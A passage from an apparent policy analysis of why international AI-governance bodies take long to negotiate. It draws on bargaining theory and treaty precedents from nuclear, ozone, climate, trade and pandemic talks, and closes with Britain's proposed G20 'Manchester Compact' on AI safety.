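Fearon's best historical evidence comes from the early Cold War. Soviet leaders refused foreign inspectors in the 1950s, and American officials said that arms control was impossible without inspections. But in a June 1955 memo, John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, gave another reason to wait: "The Soviet Bloc economy cannot indefinitely sustain the effort" to match American arms. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return. Fearon reads the arms race as a costly standoff in which Dulles expected the Soviets to give in first.

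Some historians think that American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could have got. If so, the bargaining was not a war of attrition, which requires both sides to prefer either deal to no deal. A side that prefers no deal is not holding out for better terms, and offering them might not persuade it to join.

The long dispute over seats on the IAEA's board, from 1977 to 1999, fits Fearon's model well. A seat lasts for decades, members disagreed mainly about who should get one, and those already on the board lost nothing while the dispute continued. The 1946 plan fits less well, since Stalin would probably have built his bomb under any terms the United States could accept. Russia's position on autonomous weapons is similar, since Russia said existing law was enough and gave no sign of wanting a different treaty.

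The test-ban talks of 1994 to 1996 had features that are linked to faster agreement in the model: a deadline, checks that worked mostly from a distance, and little to give up for the powers that had already stopped testing. Even so, the negotiators finished the text quickly in part because they postponed the question of whether it would ever take effect.

In negotiating an AI agency, governments may discount the future more heavily for some clauses than for others. They probably expect a limit on computing power to become outdated within a few years, which gives them less reason to fight over the exact number. They can't expect a veto or a permanent seat to lapse that soon, since the five UN Security Council vetoes that states accepted in 1945 are still in force. If this is right, negotiators would spend much more time on who controls the agency than on its first technical rules.

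### Depth needs enforcement

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, challenged scholars who thought international bodies needed better advice, technical help and ways of settling disputes more than they needed sanctions. Those scholars had noticed that most states keep most treaties without any threat of punishment. Downs and his co-authors based their challenge on the idea of depth, meaning how much an agreement makes states change their behavior.

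Downs and colleagues replied that governments choose which treaties to sign, and may keep them because they have chosen easy ones. They illustrated this with a story about a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts. An orchestra whose rehearsals the board has cut makes no more mistakes than one that still rehearses, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that her orchestra now plays easier music.

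A model of two countries that tax each other's imports shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Without a treaty, both charge a tariff of 100 per cent. The more a treaty cuts tariffs, the more each country gains by cheating, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods without cooperation is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but no threat, not even ending cooperation for ever, can protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Different inputs would change these figures, but deeper cuts would still need stronger punishment.

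Downs and colleagues then looked at American arms agreements since 1945 and found few that were both deep and unenforced. The 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. The next agreement, signed in 1979, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The later treaties that made large cuts came as the Soviet Union was changing or collapsing, so nobody knows how many weapons it would have kept without them.

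In trade, commitments and enforcement grew together. Under the old world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When governments agreed on much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also changed the rule so that a ruling stood unless every member voted to reject it. By contrast, the great powers negotiated an ambitious naval treaty in Washington after the First World War but gave it weak enforcement, and several of them cheated. The Japanese battleship *Yamato* was 95 per cent heavier than Japan had announced.

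This evidence is only suggestive, because it depends on what states would have done without a treaty, which nobody can observe. Fearon also objects that if weak enforcement had been the main obstacle to deep arms cuts, leaders would have been unhappy about it and looked for remedies. American officials in the 1950s instead mostly thought they would do better by building more weapons.

The argument still helps explain why governments negotiate rules and powers together. A government that wants AI companies to give up something valuable also needs a way to catch, and perhaps punish, those that do not, so it has to bargain over inspectors as well as the rule. A treaty that requires little can do without inspectors, which removes the hardest part of the negotiation.

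### When more members need not mean weaker rules

Downs and colleagues suggested that a trade-off between breadth and depth may explain why large bodies tend to be shallow and deep ones often have few members, but they said they did not know whether the trade-off was real. If it is, the founders of an AI agency must choose between the two, and either choice gives someone a reason to object.

The usual argument for a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules assumes that every member must follow the same rule. For example, eleven states might each want a different limit on pollution. If only the five strictest join and decide by majority, they will choose the limit that the third strictest prefers. If all eleven join, they will choose the sixth strictest state's limit, so the reluctant members weaken the rule for everybody.

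Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the trade-off between wider membership and stricter limits disappears if members can accept different limits. In his example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2. One of the four proposes the terms, and every state it invites must accept them.

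| Pollution from | No treaty | Treaty without the fifth state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state proposing the terms | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the next three | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| The fifth state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| All five together | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Bringing in the fifth state makes the treaty stronger. The new member cuts its own pollution by a third, and because of that benefit the next three agree to cut much further than they would have done alone. Only the proposer cuts slightly less. Gilligan points to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which set different levels for different countries. It took effect in 1989 with only twenty-nine states and the European Community, but they accounted for 82 per cent of the world's use of the main chemicals it limited. By contrast, all members of the EU's single currency share one money supply, and governments did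 argue about leaving some countries out.

The model cannot explain delay, because its states know everything about each other's interests and can offer any combination of limits, so they always agree in the first round. The fifth state would prefer to stay outside and benefit from the others' cuts, and it joins only because its refusal would stop the treaty, whereas real treaties usually start without some important states.

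Still, Gilligan's distinction separates the parts of an AI agreement that can vary by state from the parts all states must share. The Council of Europe treaty let each government decide how to deal with private companies, which brought in signatories that had threatened to stay out. It did so by letting some states do less, without asking more of the others. The strict drafts for an AI agency set the same limit on training runs for every state, and the trade-off between broad membership and strict terms appears under that condition. Governments could negotiate different limits, but they would still share one governing board and one rule for ordering inspections.

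Research on actual agreements does not support a simple trade-off between depth and participation either. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) argues that treating depth as a single quantity is misleading because it has several dimensions, such as how specific the obligations are. *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* (Chacha and Nussipov) argues that breadth limits depth only in a group of countries' first trade agreement, because their interests differ most then. An AI agency would be a first agreement for nearly all its members.

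### How long negotiations last

Few researchers have measured why some negotiations take longer than others. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, noted that almost no systematic data existed. For 170 agreements, they recorded how long the talks lasted, how many states were involved and who wrote the first proposal. Most later work covers trade, where there are many similar agreements to compare.

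| Study | Sample | Main finding on length |
|---|---|---|
| Simonelli | 168 multilateral agreements on various subjects | A first proposal by an intergovernmental body goes with longer talks on security and shorter talks on other subjects |
| Moser and Rose | 88 regional trade agreements, 1988 to 2009 | Talks last longer with more countries and with countries from different regions |
| Mölders | Trade agreements | Deeper agreements take longer to negotiate and to ratify |
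| Lechner and Wüthrich | 198 trade negotiations since 1990 | Democracies finish faster, unless the agreement goes far beyond their earlier ones |

*On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* (Mölders, 2016) comes closest to testing whether depth causes delay. In that study, deeper trade agreements took longer both to negotiate and to ratify. Deeper agreements are those that cover more subjects or cut more barriers. They seldom give foreign officials the right to enter a country's laboratories, so the result may not apply to inspectorates.

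Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, compared each new agreement with those the same countries had signed before, and suggest one reason why deeper agreements take longer to negotiate. Democracies usually finish sooner because elected leaders want a deal to show voters before the next election. They lose this advantage when an agreement goes beyond a country's earlier commitments on about 19 per cent or more of the provisions, because voters can no longer tell how it will affect them. Investment, services, intellectual property and product standards caused the most trouble. Rules in these areas affect how a country runs its own economy, as rules on AI companies would.

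The number of countries matters too. Moser and Rose also observe in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* that the rounds of world trade talks grew longer as more countries took part. The UN's AI panel is an exception, since 193 states agreed on it in less than a year. They could have decided by vote, and the panel required very little of them, whereas each party to a trade agreement must accept real obligations.

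Of the four findings, only the one in Simonelli's *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011) covers security. It does not show that international bodies slow down security talks by making proposals, because governments may leave a proposal to such a body when they already disagree. The disagreement would then explain both why the body made the proposal and why the talks took longer. It is also unclear whether an AI agreement would behave like a security agreement or like one on trade and technology, since governments treat AI as both.

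### The talks that leave no agreement

Samples of signed agreements leave out failed negotiations, which are common even in trade. Of the trade negotiations that the United States and Canada each began between 1980 and 2020, 33 failed, after a combined total of at least 161 years of talks. These failures made up about 42 per cent of the American attempts and half of the Canadian ones.

Studying only agreed texts probably makes the effect of strong powers look smaller than it is. Of the five attempts to create an inspectorate since 1946, such a sample would include the IAEA, the chemical weapons treaty and the test ban, but miss the atomic authority and the biological weapons protocol, which were proposed with strong powers and never agreed. It would also miss the autonomous weapons talks, which have already lasted longer than the negotiation of the chemical weapons treaty.

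Researchers can partly correct for this by including unfinished talks and recording how long they have lasted so far, but they still miss negotiations that governments never started because they expected them to fail. Lechner and Wüthrich dealt with part of the problem by first estimating which countries begin trade talks at all. An equivalent study for AI would have to include the proposals for an inspectorate that governments have so far ignored, so researchers can learn little about such a body from the length of completed talks.

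### Measuring what states hand over

Comparing powers also requires a way to measure them. A project led by Hooghe and Marks scored 76 international organisations for each year from 1950, or from their founding if later, to 2010. As *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* (2017) explains, the researchers read treaties and rules of procedure and recorded who sets the agenda, who takes the final decision, whether states can opt out, whether they must ratify the result, and who settles disputes. They did this separately for subjects such as budgets, new members and policy.

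States can delegate a power to an independent body, such as a secretariat or court, or pool it, which means they keep the decision but take it together, so one state may have to accept what the others choose. States are cautious about delegation even in established organisations. In 2010, 27 of 76 such organisations had no independent body to settle disputes.

Inspectorates differ in how much power states delegate to international staff and how much they pool among themselves. The chemical weapons treaty delegates more, because an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it, while the test-ban treaty requires the council's approval first. Both bodies would count as inspectorates in a simple ranking of powers. But a state that distrusts international staff would find the test-ban treaty's rule much easier to accept, and one that distrusts the other members might prefer the chemical weapons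 treaty's.

The scores describe written rules, which can differ greatly from practice. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, for example, kept its formal authority when it ran out of judges. The project also covers only organisations that exist, so, like the studies of negotiation length, it leaves out talks that failed. It can show how much authority states have handed over, but not how much they refused to hand over in those talks.

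## Designs meant to shorten the wait

If strong bodies take a long time to create mainly because states disagree over who will have lasting control of them, founders can save time by postponing that dispute, starting with fewer states, or reusing a bargain others have already struck. Governments have tried all three, with mixed results.

### A general treaty first, details later

A framework convention sets out broad duties and creates a plenary, whose members later negotiate detailed protocols. Koivurova and Pölönen describe this as a common way for environmental treaties to keep up with changing circumstances. Governments can agree on the convention fairly quickly because it requires little of them. They can also save time on the protocols. In 1996, when governments were preparing a climate protocol, the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) pointed out in a note that the protocol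 could use the convention's existing staff, committees and plenary.

The ozone layer is the best precedent and the climate a discouraging one.

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention adopted | March 1985 | May 1992 |
| First protocol with binding limits adopted | September 1987 | December 1997 |
| Protocol in force | January 1989 | February 2005 |
| From framework to limits in force | 3 years 9 months | 12 years 9 months |
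| United States | Ratified the protocol | Signed but never ratified it |

The ozone and climate conventions had much the same design, so the design cannot explain the difference. Two months after governments adopted the ozone convention, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A small number of companies made most of the harmful chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, came to support limits while it worked on substitutes. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from nearly every part of an economy. The climate convention's members also postponed the argument over voting rules and never settled it, so their plenary still works by consensus, which has slowed its decisions.

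AI has something in common with both. A few companies build the most advanced models, just as a few companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, but the AI companies have no substitute to sell if governments restrict their models.

In *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester argued that regulating a fast-moving technology too early could hold back useful products and regulating it too late could let dangerous ones onto the market. They thought a framework convention could avoid both mistakes. Governments never negotiated one for nanotechnology. The Council of Europe has adopted one for AI, but nobody has begun a protocol to it.

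### A small group with deep commitments

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, recommend starting with the states that want the most cooperation, then admitting others in descending order of how much they want. They argue that this greatly eases the trade-off between having many members and cooperating deeply, and they tested the idea on the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

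Suppose eleven states want pollution cuts of 60, 55, 50 and so on down to 10 per cent. All eleven would settle on 35 per cent, but the five that want the deepest cuts would choose 50 per cent and could then require each newcomer to accept that figure.

The founders also have to protect the 50 per cent cut after the others join, because eight of the eleven members would then prefer a weaker one. Under majority voting, these eight could lower it back to 35 per cent. If weakening the rule requires three quarters of the members, they need nine votes and fall one short, so the cut stays at 50 per cent. The example makes the strong assumption that even the least willing state would rather accept the strict rule than stay out.

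European integration is the strongest precedent. In May 1950, France proposed a common authority for coal and steel, which were then the basic materials of war. Six states signed the treaty in April 1951, and it took effect in July 1952, little more than two years after the proposal. The authority could check companies' records and fine them. Britain had refused to take part, and when it joined the European Communities in 1973, it had to accept most of the rules the six had written.

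Other large organisations grew differently. Gilligan points out that the postwar trade agreement included India, one of the world's most protectionist countries, from 1948, and that many later members were former colonies that were admitted easily. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with thirty-nine members, and its designers wanted as many as possible. Growth can also weaken an agreement. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* suggests that a body with no such trade-off at its founding may develop one as it admits more states, and examines world trade talks, where members decide by consensus.

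The states most eager for AI verification are not the ones with the most advanced models, so twenty of them could inspect one another's data centres next year and learn almost nothing about the systems that worry them. The six founders of the European Coal and Steel Community included both France and Germany, whose rivalry it was meant to contain. A comparable AI group would have to include the United States and China from the start.

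### New tasks for an existing organisation

An existing organisation already has seats, voting rules and staff, so governments need to negotiate only the new task. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* predicts that governments will extend existing mandates more often than they create new bodies. Some extensions would not need a treaty. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) suggest that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, could apply its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

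The IAEA's inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are the main precedent for giving new work to an existing agency, but that work was still nuclear. If governments wanted the IAEA to inspect AI data centres, they would probably have to amend its statute, and its members have been unable to bring an amendment about board seats into force since 1999. Disputes over those seats would also extend to AI, because current board members would gain a say over it whatever their role in the field, and states without a seat would have a new reason to demand one.

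### Starting before everyone has ratified

A low ratification threshold prevents a few slow or hostile governments from delaying everyone else, but a body may then open without the states it most needs. Negotiators sometimes try to solve this with a threshold based on states' importance as well as their number. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, needed 55 ratifications, including from developed countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States, with 36 per cent, rejected the protocol in 2001, Russia, with 17 per cent, could by itself prevent it from entering into force. Russia ratified in late 2004, some months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

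The Paris climate agreement of 2015 had a similar double threshold, based on world emissions, and took effect in less than eleven months. Governments choose their own targets under it, so they had little to fear from ratifying early.

A threshold based on computing power would have a stronger effect because, by Gomes's figures, the United States has about 75 per cent of the capacity in AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. If a treaty required members with more than 25 per cent of the total, it could not take effect without the United States, and if it required more than 85 per cent, it could not take effect without China either. A threshold that guarantees a country's participation also lets that country block the treaty by not joining.

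Provisional operation avoids the wait for ratification. The test-ban commission in Vienna runs its sensors this way. The longest example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which operated provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, because the US Congress never approved the organisation that was supposed to run it. Members could keep older laws that conflicted with parts of the agreement, which made it easy to start but left some trade barriers in place.

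A government may also find that provisional duties are more serious than it expected. Russia signed a treaty on energy investment in 1994 and applied it provisionally, but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators still ordered Russia to pay about 50 billion dollars to shareholders of the oil company Yukos for breaking the treaty, which gives government lawyers good reason to be wary of provisional clauses. Before ratification, the staff of an AI agency could test monitoring equipment and agree on methods, but they could hardly enter a company's data centre unless a law obliged the company to let them in.

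### Limits that can change without a new treaty

Negotiators can also leave numerical limits to a body that can revise them. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limit on a chemical already on its list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The new limit binds every member without ratification. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. In 1990 they agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

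AI negotiators need such a procedure much more, because a fixed number would become outdated before they finished writing the treaty. The table shows what would happen to the strict drafts' limit of 10²⁴ operations if better methods kept cutting the computing needed for a given ability by about two thirds a year.

| If the text takes as long as that of | Years | Operations then needed for what takes 10²⁴ today |
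|---|---|---|
| The UN AI panel | 0.9 | 4 × 10²³ |
| The nuclear test ban | 2.7 | 5 × 10²² |
| The Council of Europe's AI treaty | 4.7 | 6 × 10²¹ |

In the last case, a company could train a model that the drafters had meant to ban while staying below 10²², the level at which the drafts start to require approval. Ratification would add more years, so a treaty with a fixed threshold might be obsolete before it took effect.

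An adjustable limit brings back the argument about control, because a government that accepts one does not know what it will have to do in five years and will care more about who votes on the adjustments. One compromise is to let members opt out. Under the whaling convention, a state that objects in time is not bound by a new limit, and Norway, which objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling, still hunts whales. An opt-out would make an AI treaty easier to sign, but the leading AI powers would be the most likely to use it.

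### When a crisis helps

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments may agree on binding AI rules only after a disaster has made the consequences of inaction too serious. The nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 supports this argument. By 26 September, five months later, governments had adopted two conventions at the IAEA, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping them. The convention on warnings needed only three states to join and took effect in October.

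Governments agreed quickly on the conventions that followed the Chernobyl accident, which required little beyond telling neighbours about an accident and cooperating afterwards. Much of the work was ready. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the two years before Chernobyl, and its diplomats and experts already met in Vienna. A treaty on the safety of the power stations themselves took until 1994, and under it governments review one another's reports, with no international inspectors.

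COVID-19 killed far more people but had a weaker effect on international rules. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020, but its members did not adopt a Pandemic Agreement until 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. They left its most disputed subject to an annex. Countries that find a dangerous virus are supposed to share samples and genetic data quickly, and many developing countries want a guaranteed share of the resulting vaccines in return. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns to Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that African governments call these two kinds of sharing "inseparable pillars". The agreement cannot operate until members agree on the annex.

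The Pandemic Agreement is a framework treaty, but its unfinished annex holds up the rest, so it lacks the main advantage that let the ozone convention take effect while its protocol was under negotiation. WHO members now aim to complete the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*. Even so, some delegations agreed in September 2026 that, given the stakes, there was no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

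To explain why the two crises had such different effects, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when it hurts all the major powers equally, its cause is clear, experts are trusted and a suitable institution already exists. During the pandemic, governments blamed one another for the virus, competed for vaccines and distrusted the WHO. The researchers chose only a few cases, so their conditions are more a hypothesis than a finding, but the condition about equal harm fits bargaining theory. In Fearon's model, states agree sooner when going without an agreement hurts them more. If a disaster hurts one side far more than the other, the side that suffered less can hold out for better terms.

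An AI disaster could easily fail to meet these conditions. If a cyberattack shut down American banks, for instance, investigators might need months to decide whether a criminal, a foreign government or a malfunctioning model caused it, and China might have suffered no damage.

Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements, divided into parts that they could adopt separately. They cite the 2016 Kigali amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which limits a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. An American-led draft existed years before adoption was politically possible. It shortened the last stage but not the wait for political agreement. They also want states to settle an agreement's main obligations, and the general terms of its enforcement, at the drafting stage. For an AI inspectorate these are the hardest questions, and governments have little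 reason to settle them while the crisis is hypothetical.

### Can a weak start block something stronger?

All these designs let governments begin with less than they may eventually need, and critics fear that governments will then go no further. A government under pressure to act on AI can point to the new body as its answer, and diplomats and money will go to it. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, list "hollowness" in new mechanisms as one of two main risks for global AI governance, along with rival sets of rules. In the autonomous weapons talks, Russia resisted binding rules inside the existing forum and also opposed discussing them anywhere else.

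Supporters of starting small reply that institutions gain powers as they operate. Downs and colleagues write that multilateral organisations do not "spring forth full blown". The IAEA's inspectors are the usual example, but they gained their wider powers mainly because of a separate treaty and a scandal in Iraq.

What governments do after a weak body opens is better evidence of whether it helps or hinders the creation of a stronger one than a comparison of weak and strong bodies. Governments tend to create weak bodies where they disagree most, and they might have agreed on nothing stronger anyway. If critics are right, calls for a stronger body should fade, and opponents should cite the existing one as a reason to refuse. If supporters are right, the calls should continue, and members should widen the body's mandate when they review it, even without a disaster.

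Calls for new AI institutions have continued so far. Six months after the UN panel started work, twenty governments asked for an institution that could enable verification. The review of the panel that begins in autumn 2027 will be more informative, because governments will then have to decide whether to give the panel more to do.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain is about to try one of the fastest routes, an agreement on principles with no new body. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, the Compact would have four elements:

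- people can make AI do what they want, notice when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham cited urgency as the reason, telling a parliamentary committee that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that his government will seek the international agreement before introducing its own AI law. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Britain takes over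 the G20 chair later that month, which leaves about a year to agree on a text.

The G20 has advantages for this purpose because it includes the United States, China, the European Union, India and Japan but is much smaller than the UN, and its declarations don't need to be ratified. But its members usually decide by consensus, and it has no permanent secretariat to check whether they keep their promises. According to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026), the group cannot compel anybody, though governments do cite its wording when they act at home.

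Burnham hopes to follow the example of Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, according to the Greek news site Enikos's 4 December summary of a Politico analysis. In April 2009, less than seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, Brown and the other leaders created the Financial Stability Board by enlarging an existing forum. All the major economies were then losing money from the same crisis. The only existing body Burnham could enlarge is the network of AI institutes, which does not include China, and AI has not yet caused governments a shared loss.

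Britain is proposing principles rather than a new body, which avoids the dispute over seats and gives the United States less to refuse. In September 2026 American officials asked G20 members to create no new institutions for AI, and a compact without a body would respect that request. It may still not satisfy President Trump. He told the UN General Assembly the same month that the United States rejects any global scheme to control the technology, according to The Next Web's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but called warnings of human extinction a hoax.

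China has been more open to international oversight, but it prefers the UN to smaller groups of rich countries. Wilkinson and colleagues also think China cannot accept outsiders examining its companies' confidential models. The third element of the Compact would raise that problem unless each country could choose its own independent experts. China might agree to let Chinese experts check Chinese developers, but other governments would then have to trust those experts' findings. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) considers both powers' support necessary. According to Politico's analysis, the British government is also divided and has very little time.

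Incident reporting looks like the easiest element to agree on. Governments adopted a similar convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, and American and Chinese officials have already discussed warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Agreeing on human control will be harder, as the autonomous weapons talks showed.

The Compact could also show whether a weak start helps or gets in the way. A text that names who will do the checking and sets a date for governments to review the results would give them something to build on. Norway and Finland launched their call for international control of AI the day before Burnham presented his plan at the UN, according to the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. If G20 members sign the Compact in 2027 and then tell Norway and Finland that no further institution is needed, that will support the critics' view that a weak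 start gets in the way.
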